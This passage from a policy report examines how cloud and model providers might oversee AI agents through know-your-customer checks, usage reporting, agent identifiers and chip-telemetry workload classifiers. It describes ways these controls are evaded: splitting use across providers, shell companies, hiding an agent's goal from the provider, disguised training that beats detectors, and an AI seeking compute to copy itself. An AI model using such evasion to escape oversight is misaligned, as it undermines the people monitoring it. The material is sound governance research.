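Cloud companies can see less of what their customers do than banks can, which weakens the comparison between them. A bank can see the amount of each payment and who sent and received it, so it can ask why a bakery is receiving large sums from a shipping company. A cloud company can see which chips a customer uses and for how many hours, but its contracts usually forbid it to look at the customer's work. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes this technically impossible. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose can be hard to verify in practice.

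### What cloud companies could do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for compute providers, the companies that supply computing power to AI developers. As securers, they protect model weights and customers' data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some facts about the work, such as whether a developer has reported a large training run. As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer's access. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities for governments and refuse to let some of them board.

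In many cases the compute provider would share its records only if it found a violation or received a warrant. For very large training runs, regulators might require a report in advance.

Only the enforcer role comes close to addressing agents directly. One example Heim and colleagues give is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. That would help with an agent that had visibly got out of control, but the compute provider would have to notice it first.

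Heim and colleagues think compute providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. A large training run needs closely connected chips, and the customer usually has to specify those connections when ordering. But providers would need access to the data or code to learn what kind of data a customer was training on.

For inference, the compute provider may not know the firms using the model. If the successor model's developer runs it on rented chips, the cloud company's customer is the developer. The translation firm and the firm with the shop agent are the developer's customers, so neither appears in the cloud company's files. Heim and colleagues deliberately excluded services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, although they thought the same four roles could help a government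 that wanted to regulate such services.

### The US rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The proposal carried out parts of two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, required the department to draft rules making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders (Department of Commerce, 2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added requirements for AI. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), cloud companies would also have to determine whether foreign customers were using US data centres to train AI models, and report the training of highly capable ones.

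The checks would have covered a company's beneficial owners as well as the company itself. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it.

Whether a model was reportable depended partly on its technical scale and partly on what someone could do with it. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* quotes a definition that covers models able to "aid or automate" parts of a cyberattack, such as finding software flaws or writing deceptive messages. A good general model can do both, whether its developer plans to sell translations or agents. The proposal did not cover American customers, and a foreign firm that only ran a finished model would have had its identity checked without triggering the AI report. Heim and colleagues wanted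 to extend the checks to American customers with very large training runs, but not to the many smaller customers who use the results.

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, the proposal lost the legal basis for its AI part, although Trump himself had issued the older order on identity checks. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), an IANS news story, describes a bill that two members of Congress were backing in June 2026 to encourage reporting by cloud companies. It would let the companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, which suggests that no general duty to report was in force.

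### Renting the chips that one may not buy

Since then, most activity has come from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had concluded that its rules did not cover providing cloud computing. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

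On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). After the House vote, it went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins), and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The research institute IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, its brief on the Senate version, that the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

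The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead under its existing powers with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A data centre that already serves such companies on that scale has 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change.

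The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of these chips.

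Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule applies to running advanced models as well as training them. But 760 chips, used efficiently, could run about 40,000 copies of the shop agent at 100 million tokens a month each. Allowing for the lower efficiency of inference, 10,000 might be more realistic, but either number is far more than a single shopkeeper needs.

The rule also exempts a type of service, which no training-compute threshold does. A data centre needs no licence to supply computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a website shows to each visitor. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. A government can therefore write a rule about chips that distinguishes between uses, and a similar exemption could in principle cover translation.

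Such an exemption is harder to enforce than to write. An online retailer could rent 1,000 chips for recommendations and later use half of them to run agents without changing its name or owners. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule covers later changes of use, but someone has to detect them.

### A version for inference

Egan and Heim left inference for later work. A KYC scheme that covered it would need checks at two levels. Cloud companies would check customers who rent many chips, and model providers (companies that sell access to a running model) would check customers who buy a large volume of output. Without the second level, the records would show the model's developer but not its customers. Resellers would also need to check their large customers, because otherwise the records would show only the reseller.

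The threshold for model providers could be 50 million tokens a month, counted across all of a customer's accounts. The shop agent uses twice that. Translating a contract takes about 20,000 tokens, so a translation firm would reach the threshold at 2,500 contracts a month. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe would stay far below it.

For each customer above the threshold, the model provider would verify the company and its beneficial owners, using the 25% test from the 2024 proposal, and check them against sanctions lists. It would record which models the customer used, the customer's monthly token use and stated purpose, and whether the customer resold access. It would ideally also ask for the name of a person responsible for any system that acts without human approval. The provider would keep the file and hand it over only under a court order or when a customer matched a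 high-risk profile.

If the translation firm handles 5,000 contracts a month, the files on the two firms look like this:

| Entry | Translation firm | Firm with the shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Company and owners verified | yes | yes |
| On a sanctions list | no | no |
| Model | successor model | successor model |
| Tokens per month | 100 million | 100 million |
| Resells access | no | no |
| Stated purpose | contract translation | online retail |

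Both firms pass. The only difference is the stated purpose, and the provider can't tell from "online retail" that there is an agent, because a shop could use just as many tokens to write product descriptions and answer questions about delivery. The named person would help if the second firm answered honestly. If it left the entry blank, the provider couldn't tell from the rest of the file.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. With a threshold of 200 million tokens, neither firm would have a file. With a threshold of 1 million, the scheme would cover a translator with 50 contracts a month and many other small businesses, and the paperwork would shut out a larger number of lawful customers.

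### A few large customers or many small ones

Know-your-customer rules suit training because few customers need checking. Training the successor model took 10,000 chips for about four weeks, and anyone placing an order that large talks to a sales team. Egan and Heim expected almost every customer to be either far above or far below their threshold, so few would be misclassified.

Inference has no such gap, because a business may start with a few thousand tokens and grow to billions. It can usually sign up online without speaking to anyone. On average, the shop agent needs about 2% of the useful capacity of one H100, so a scheme designed for a few dozen training customers would have to become mostly automatic to cover inference.

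The customer might also be software. In a footnote, Egan and Heim mention an AI system that tries to obtain more computing power to copy itself, and they want checks to ensure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Here an identity check would affect agents but not services, since a translation program has no reason to open an account. But it would stop only an agent that has no legal identity to use. The shop agent has an email account and a bank account in the name of its owner's company, and could probably order more capacity as that company.

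### How well identity checks hold

Know-your-customer rules have their longest record in banking, where the results have been mixed. Egan and Heim recount that regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Other customers hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. These problems persisted even though US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on compliance by 2022.

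Export controls have had a similar problem. In the November rule, BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass them on. Its exception for companies with US headquarters depends on knowing who ultimately owns the buyer, which a shell company conceals.

Model providers have also had unwelcome customers on a large scale. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even at 1,000 tokens each, these would total 13 billion tokens, as much as 130 shop agents use in a month. Whatever checks Anthropic had did not prevent this, but it was able to name the company responsible.

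Structuring would probably be a bigger problem for inference than for training. A developer who splits a training run among several cloud companies loses the fast connections between chips, so hiding the run this way makes it slower and more expensive. Separate requests to a finished model don't need those connections. A single provider can look for accounts that share an owner, but providers would have to compare customer lists to find someone who spreads their use across several of them. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this, and suggest cryptographic methods that let companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest.

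### What a verified name is good for

KYC can be worth having even if it never identifies an agent in advance, because customer records can help investigators trace the customer after an incident. Heim and colleagues list this kind of tracing among the main purposes of record keeping.

If the shop agent takes payments and never sends the lamps, investigators can already identify the owner from the bank's KYC file. A KYC file at the model provider is more useful when the harm doesn't involve a bank, such as when the agent floods a rival shop with false reviews or breaks into its customer database. If investigators can connect the attack to an account at the model provider, they can use the verified file to identify a person to question, and the rival can sue that person.

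Know-your-customer rules also allow a provider to exclude people for what they have done. A court could bar someone who had used an agent for fraud from buying large volumes of inference, and providers could enforce the ban by checking new customers against a list. That person would also lose access to translation, but restricting one offender is much easier to justify than restricting every customer of a capable model. A provider can also cut off access within minutes, whereas a government cannot easily recall a chip it has allowed someone to buy.

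The prospect of liability may even prevent some harm. An owner who knows that the agent's actions can be traced to a verified name has a reason to limit its spending, read its messages and switch it off at night. This is probably the best argument for extending KYC rules to inference, because it puts pressure on the person who decides how much freedom the agent gets. The same rule poses little risk to the translation firm, since its system only returns a document.

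That pressure works on people with a business to lose. It would have had little effect on the state-sponsored group that built its espionage campaign around Claude Code, and it has no effect on people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, because they are not customers of any provider. Tracing also helps little if an agent causes irreversible damage before anyone complains.

Investigators would also have to connect the false reviews to one account among thousands, and they couldn't do that from a bill for 100 million tokens. They would need records of what the account had asked the model to do and which tools it had used, which the model provider is much better placed to keep than the cloud company.

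## What model providers can see of agent use and could report

The records that could trace the false reviews to one account are spread across several companies. A host rents out the chips, a model provider serves the model, an agent platform runs the agent's loop and keeps its memory, and websites and other tools carry out its actions. One company may fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code.

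### Who sees what

Suppose the shop agent reads the complaint about the broken lamp and refunds $30. The host sees only that some of its chips were busy for a few seconds. The model provider receives the complaint, the owner's standing instructions and the list of tools, and its model writes the refund request. The platform knows whether the owner had to approve the payment. The bank sees $30 leave the shop's account and may not know that software ordered the payment.

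| Party | Sees | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip host | chips in use, hours, power, network traffic | prompts and outputs |
| Model provider | account, tokens, prompts, outputs, tool requests, and the results that come back | what the agent's software does between calls, or sends to other models |
| Agent platform | goal, schedule, memory, permissions, tool calls, human approvals | what happens on a website after the agent has acted |
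| Website or tool | the requests it receives and the account behind them | the goal, the agent's other actions, and often that an agent is involved |

The platform that runs an agent has the most complete record of its use. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset from GitHub's cloud platform for coding agents, covers 635,886 sessions in about 40,000 public software projects. Its 75 million log entries include prompts, intermediate reasoning, tool calls, token counts and the files each agent read. Someone who sees only the code an agent submitted has none of this information.

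But many agents run without a platform company. If the shop's owner runs a small program like mini-swe-agent on a private server, the owner holds the records that a platform company would otherwise keep. The model provider is then the only outside company that sees most of the agent's work. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) similarly focuses on companies that serve models or agents to users, because these companies already handle the inputs and outputs and because the most capable models were available only through them in 2024. That argument is weaker now that an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can nearly match the best closed models at fixing bugs.

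Website operators could also see less agent activity than they do today. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial agent similar to OpenClaw that fetched web pages 4,389 times. About a quarter of the distinct pages accounted for 64% of the fetches. A platform can save money by storing frequently fetched pages and reusing them, but website operators would then not see the later uses.

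### What agent traffic looks like

Agents are expensive to serve, so engineers have measured agent traffic in some detail to make servers faster and cheaper. Their measurements also suggest what a provider could recognise without reading prompts.

The most striking sign of agent use is a high ratio of input to output tokens. In *AgentPerfBench*, Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026) profiled several kinds of use from recorded benchmark runs and chat logs. Coding agents took in about 355 tokens for each one they produced, while chats had single-digit ratios. Agents' ratios are high because the agent loop resends the whole history at each step, and the model often replies with only a short command.

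*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in real use. It covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. At the median, a call to the model involved 119,000 tokens of earlier history, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. Over the whole dataset, the agents read about 294 tokens for each one they wrote, but most of what they read was reused history. The ratio falls to about 12.5 if only newly processed tokens are counted. A reporting rule based on this ratio would have to specify how to count reused text.

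Agents also call the model repeatedly without waiting for a person. On average, each of the developers' requests led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. *CacheWise* (2026), which also used Claude Code traces, found that finished tool calls triggered new model calls a median of 20 times as often as users did. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 99.6% of Claude Code calls and 96.6% of Codex calls were longer than the call before.

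The largest study of general-purpose agents, *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese company Ant Group and a university in Shenzhen. It analysed 11.7 million model calls from two weeks on a platform with more than 10,000 chips. People used the platform for programming, data analysis, office work and automated operations. The median call had 70,026 tokens of input and 188 of output. Within an automatic loop, a new call typically started 8.3 seconds after the previous one. When a user's message prompted the next call, the median gap was about 17 seconds.

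Chang and colleagues examined 178,799 production agent sessions from a single day and found that many sat idle for minutes or hours between steps while keeping their conversation, tools and files ready. In their controlled tests of ten applications, one request led to an average of 14 model calls and 25 tool calls.

These averages depend heavily on a small number of very long sessions. Half of the requests in Zhu and colleagues' data needed at most one more model call after the first. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) lists an average of 83.4 calls per session for Zhu and colleagues' coding agents but only 1.6 for one commercial coding agent, fewer than the 1.9 for a commercial chat service. The recording of the commercial agent lasted two hours, so it probably cut some long sessions short.

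### Where the signs mislead

A document pipeline can produce almost all of these signs. Suppose the translation firm wants more consistent wording, so its software now sends the whole contract, the glossary and all the clauses translated so far with every call, and asks only for the next clause. If the contract has 100 clauses of 100 tokens each, and the glossary and instructions add 2,000 tokens, the average call has about 16,950 tokens of input and 100 of output, a ratio of about 170 to 1. The calls come a few seconds apart, each is longer than the last, and nobody types anything in between. A provider that saw only the traffic could easily mistake this for a coding agent.

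Tool requests are an imperfect sign that a system is an agent. The pipeline makes none, but a translation service could reasonably use a tool to look up legal terms, and a provider that counted only specially formatted tool requests could miss every command that mini-swe-agent runs.

A provider can just as easily mistake a slow agent for a person chatting. In Lau and colleagues' profiles, an agent that operates a desktop computer has a median of 1,399 input tokens and 85 output tokens per call, over 8 turns, while a chat session has 1,291 input tokens and 169 output tokens, over 10 turns. If the shop agent writes to a supplier and waits an hour for the reply, the pause looks like a person's lunch break.

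Zheng and colleagues' Ant Group data are even stronger evidence that autonomous agents are hard to identify by their size. The platform records whether a user or an automatic trigger started each task, and automatic triggers started 35.8% of them. These tasks were lighter than the ones users started. Their calls had a median input of 27,400 tokens, compared with 52,000, and the tasks were active for 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.1. Among the busiest 5% of sessions, those in which users had started every task made 80% of the calls. A rule aimed at heavy sessions would therefore mostly flag users who had requested a lot of work.

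The time of day is a better clue to automation. Tasks that users started followed the working day, while automatic tasks were spread more evenly over 24 hours. Most of the automatic tasks that recurred did so at least every half hour. An agent that checks the shop's inbox every 15 minutes would fit this pattern, and so would a translation service that checks a folder for new contracts.

A bounded coding agent is hard to tell from a general one for a different reason, which is that both are agents. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with open-weight models on several sets of tasks. The Qwen model accumulated an average of about 53,000 tokens of context per task on GAIA, a test of general assistance that often requires web research, and about 64,000 on a test of command-line work. Individual tasks varied far more than these averages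 did. Tool use differed more clearly. The general assistant spent much of its tool time searching and reading the web, while the software agents mostly ran commands and edited files.

A list of tools may therefore show how broad an agent's work is. It is much weaker evidence of whether the work has an end, because every GAIA task ends with an answer. These traffic studies compared agents with chats, or one kind of task with another, but not general agents with bounded ones. Even the Ant Group platform for "general-purpose" agents mostly ran tasks that finished within minutes.

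The clearest difference between the two firms is in their instructions. The model provider receives "run and grow this business" with every call the shop agent makes, and a program that read the prompts could probably recognise an open-ended goal. Token counts and timing don't reveal the goal. But the owner's software could leave the goal out of its calls and send the provider only small jobs, such as "draft a reply to this complaint". The provider would then have the text of every job but not the goal that connects them.

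Even grouping one agent's calls takes some work. Yuan and colleagues gave each agent its own access key to group its calls, but an ordinary customer may use one key for dozens of programs. A provider could match calls by their shared history if its contracts allow it. Morisetty, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) argue in *WAKMan* that privacy and data-sharing restrictions prevent the server in most shared deployments from recovering a request's type or its place in a conversation.

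Morisetty and colleagues' own system avoids reading prompts by comparing coded fingerprints of blocks of text, which it uses to decide what to keep in memory. In simulated traffic, one method of managing the memory worked best when agents dominated, and another when chats or single questions did. But the better method also changed when they lengthened the chats from two turns to eight while keeping the mix of traffic fixed. Knowing which method works better would therefore not let a provider reliably estimate the share of agents without seeing content.

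### What a provider could report

Usage reporting is a duty on a provider to tell an authority how customers use its models or chips. A report could include more than the token totals in a know-your-customer file. For the two firms, with the translation firm running its original software, a month might look like this:

| Entry | Translation firm | Firm with the shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 million | 100 million |
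| Tool requests | none | several thousand, some of them payments |
| Longest session | a few minutes | all month |
| Stated goal | translate contracts | run and grow an online shop |
| Incidents | none | one refund to the wrong customer |

This report distinguishes between the firms, which the identity file could not do. How well it would work for other customers depends on details that are harder to standardise.

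The names of the tools an agent uses may not show much about what it did. Zhu and colleagues counted more than 80 different tools, but the three most common made up over 80% of all tool calls. For Claude Code, these were the command line and the tools for reading and editing files. An agent can use a command line to sort photographs or to send money, so a report of 4,000 command-line calls would not show which it had done. Reporting payments, sent messages and purchases of computing power separately would be more useful, but the provider would have to look inside the commands to identify them.

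Session length is also unreliable, since the owner can restart the agent every morning with a summary of its work so far. An authority could instead ask how long an account has run without a human message. But a timer can send the model an instruction in the same form as a person would, and the provider may not be able to tell the difference. Ant Group knew who had started each task because it ran the platform as well as the models.

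Activity logs would fill many of these gaps. Chan and colleagues propose that providers and tool companies record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The logs could cover only actions above a certain importance, or everything an agent does in a risky field. They could also include how long the agent has run and whether it writes to a lasting memory. Logs may have to be kept after an agent stops, because some harms appear only then, or after its owner has started another agent with the same memory. Keeping that much content also creates privacy risks.

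A provider can do some monitoring without keeping logs. Chan and colleagues compare this to a filter that deletes an abusive message without saving the conversation. A similar filter could pause a payment above $1,000 until the owner confirms it. This works best for clear rules, since the filter has to act immediately. A slow campaign of false reviews would be harder to catch, because each review may look harmless by itself.

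Incident reports need the least surveillance, but the provider may be the last to learn of an incident. The rival shop notices the false reviews, and the customer whose refund went to someone else complains to the shop or the bank. Those affected need a way to tell the model provider which agent was involved.

### Names for agents

Chan and colleagues propose an agent identifier, a mark on messages or requests that shows an agent is involved and possibly which one. Its designers have to decide which actions carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent. The shop agent could attach an identifier to its payments but not to its web searches. The bank might see the full identifier, while a customer who emailed the shop might learn only that software wrote the reply.

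An identifier can also lead to an "agent card", which could describe the underlying model and its test results, the people and companies responsible, the tools the agent can use, and the goals and permissions its user has given it. If people reported that an agent was running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on its transactions to find its card, then ask the provider to investigate the agent or shut it down.

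The goals and permissions on an agent card come closest, of anything a provider could report, to separating general agents from bounded services. A bounded service's card might say "translate this contract, no access to tools", while a general agent's might say "grow this business, may spend $5,000 a month". But the user supplies the goal, so an owner who wanted less attention could write "customer service", and the provider would have to compare the card with the agent's behaviour to find out whether it was accurate.

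Banks and websites could encourage honest identification by refusing agents without an identifier from a trusted source. Chan and colleagues note that an agent might evade this by using a website as a person would, or by presenting false identity documents. They also worry that such refusals would push people towards a few approved companies. As remedies, they suggest creating a free, independent service to certify identifiers, much as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt issues certificates to secure websites, or requiring identifiers only for the riskiest tools, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

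*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* likewise urged governments in 2024 to support standards for agent identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Official work has begun in the United States but is at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from the federal standards agency, asks how organisations should identify their agents, what information an agent's identity needs, and how to issue and revoke the cryptographic keys that prove it. The paper came out in February and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a November talk on the agency's next steps.

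The draft's questions are mainly about security inside an organisation, such as which agent may open which files, but one could help tell agents from services. NIST asks whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or depend on the task. If each identity expired when its task ended, a translation job would need one for a few minutes. The shop agent would have to keep renewing its identity, which would leave a record of work that never finishes. An owner could disguise this by declaring a new task every day, but the bank could still notice that the same account kept returning.

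### How much of this already exists

Model providers already have much of what they would need to report usage, because they need it for billing and security. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a companion to the study of hardware controls, rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI when it runs. The ratings draw on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on a lighter survey of Amazon. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, including counting tokens, tracing requests to an account, limiting which tools an agent may use, and suspending a customer. Two more could be ready within two or three years, two need longer research, and one, measuring the energy of each request, is speculative.

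Token counts kept for billing are not yet a finished control, because a provider does not need to prove them to a government. Anthropic and Google also cryptographically sign some of a model's reasoning, and Google signs tool requests too, so that each company can check that nobody has altered what it signed when it comes back. Ansari notes that outsiders cannot yet use such signatures to verify where a tool request came from.

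Ansari then considers how well each mechanism would work against someone trying to defeat it. That could be the model's developer, the company that runs it, a user, or someone who retrains it, with low, medium or state-level resources. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only six against a user with medium resources and three against a state.

None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Seventeen fail, and the other three offer partial protection: secure hardware that certifies which model is running, signatures on tool calls, and limits on the rate of use. Most of the mechanisms depend on an honest company to keep the records and apply the rules, and a government with its own servers can simply do neither. (The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage was a user in this scheme, which is why Anthropic had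 a chance to detect it.)

These ratings are judgements. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, gave five the same rating, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. The ratings measure how well a mechanism resists evasion, not whether it can distinguish an agent from a service. For example, token counting is hard for an ordinary user to evade, but it gives identical totals for the two firms.

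One of the twenty mechanisms is meant to sort work by type. Many large models contain "experts", which are groups of weights, and use only a few of these groups for each token. A provider could log which experts a request activates and infer whether it involves reasoning, recalling facts, writing code or interpreting images. None of the companies offers such logs to customers, and Ansari rates the method as a few years away. The shop agent and a service that answers questions about scanned contracts would probably both produce a mixture of all four types.

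### Combining signals before anyone opens the logs

Goemans, Altman and colleagues suggest a way for cloud companies to examine content while opening few customers' records. An automated classifier would check for signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as developing a pathogen, and another program would check for unusual jumps in inference compute. If both flagged a problem, the company could have grounds to inspect selected raw logs, unless the activity fitted the legitimate work of a customer it had already verified.

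Requiring two signals could greatly reduce the number of logs that people read. If each signal flagged one account in 100 and the two were unrelated, only one account in 10,000 would trigger both. But the signals would often be related. A security company that searches a bank's software for flaws uses a lot of compute on material that looks like preparation for an attack, so it could trigger both every night. The exception for verified customers is therefore important, as are the identity checks it relies on.

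Goemans and colleagues have considerable doubts about their own proposal. Misuse may not use enough extra compute to stand out, especially as heavy inference becomes normal. Monitoring content at the necessary scale may not be legal or commercially workable. If a customer runs its own model on rented chips, the host might need better confidential-computing technology to check the content without exposing it. Cloud companies would also have to coordinate with one another.

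The proposal is also designed to find dangerous work. Neither its classifier nor its check for a jump in compute would flag the shop agent, which writes about lamps and uses about 2% of one chip. A provider could train the classifier to look for open-ended goals instead, and replace the compute check with one for payment tools combined with activity at all hours. That version might well find the shop agent, but it would also flag every honest shopkeeper with a similar agent. A program would also have to read every customer's instructions, including the translation firm's.

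## Whether chip measurements can reveal the kind of workload

A chip's power draw, memory use, temperature and data exchange with other chips all vary with the kind of computation it runs, and an inspector can measure them without reading anyone's instructions. Some of these measurements are telemetry, which the hardware produces about its own activity, and an inspector can take others with separate instruments. Workload classification means using such measurements to infer what kind of computation is running. It appeals to governments partly because it might also work when a company runs its own model and no outside provider keeps records.

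### What training looks like from outside

Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because the chip must also calculate corrections to the weights (the backward pass) and apply them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a developer can shift this energy use but cannot remove it without giving up some of the training.

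The chip's power draw dips briefly during the update, because the chip spends most of that time moving weights in and out of memory and does little arithmetic. In a run on many chips, power draw also falls by about 30% each time the chips stop calculating to exchange their corrections. This cycle repeats about once a second in the published measurements that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) builds on.

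Inference has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). For each new token, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

### How well classifiers recognise training

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would limit training but not inference and so requires a way to tell them apart. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the counters already built into Nvidia chips are enough to do this. They read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, on nine chip models ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency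 mining. They classified each half-minute of readings with a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the readings from chips that were not training. If a cloud company ran only inference on 10,000 chips, that rate would produce about 300 false flags every half-minute. The company could require more certainty before acting, but it would then miss more real training. Waiting for several flags in a row would help only if the mistakes were random, not if the classifier kept misjudging the same customers.

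Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the classifier. They tested it on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of its training data. Detection fell to between 43 and 87% for the hardest disguises, whose designers could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. For disguised training spread over several chips in one machine, detection was at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for detecting large runs, although these machines had at most eight chips.

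In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a single H200 chip from outside by clamping a current probe around its power cables. Each recording lasted five seconds, at 10 million readings a second. The 930 undisguised recordings covered 17 open-weight models, each during both training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

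A further 680 recordings covered disguised training. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, depending on the disguise and the model. When the classifier had learned from three disguises and was tested on the fourth, it detected at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises and 48 to 88% for the other. Adding a test for the weight update raised the detection rate for that disguise to at least 98%.

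A government may not want a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks clog, so they tracked it with a technique that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. In five-minute recordings, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings of inference. It needs only two meter readings a second. Against the most effective disguise they found, it still caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small-scale test, that disguise required 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

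These results are simulated, and the researchers have not checked their model of inference power against real measurements. The method detects a rhythm that large batches of inference can share with training, so a translation firm that processes the day's contracts together overnight might be mistaken for one training a model. The test does not cover training runs that do not synchronize their chips.

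### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Power readings are worse at showing how much computation took place than what kind it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only power. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the researchers found that one operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. One joule could therefore have powered anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. Cooling and idle power add to the uncertainty.

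From these ranges they calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that would be consistent with a power reading. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others. This bound assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the person hiding the work, which may be impossible in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times the declared-format maximum. With the most restrictions on the operator and the most help for the inspector, such as permission to re-run the declared work, the upper bound fell to 0.059.

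That limit is useful for finding a large secret training run but of little use against a single agent. The shop agent needs on average only about 2.5% of an A100's top speed, so even the tightest limit allows two such agents on every chip.

### Checking work against a declaration

An inspector can ask the operator to declare what a chip will do and then watch for anything else, without having to learn what forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. A model fitted only to this work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, disguised or not. Running continuously, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about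 three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the rate for a busy server could be much higher. The AI model was also tiny, with 168 million weights. A commercial host runs many models under changing demand and would have to record all of that work in advance.

The check depends on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice this mistake at once. If training runs during the recording, however, the monitor can classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore need to witness the recordings and occasionally test the monitor with work they know to be training. They also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a single day's recordings wrongly flagged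 29% of the token generation on other days.

An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was correctly in alarm almost continuously during ordinary non-AI work, because that work was undeclared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### The trusted equipment each method needs

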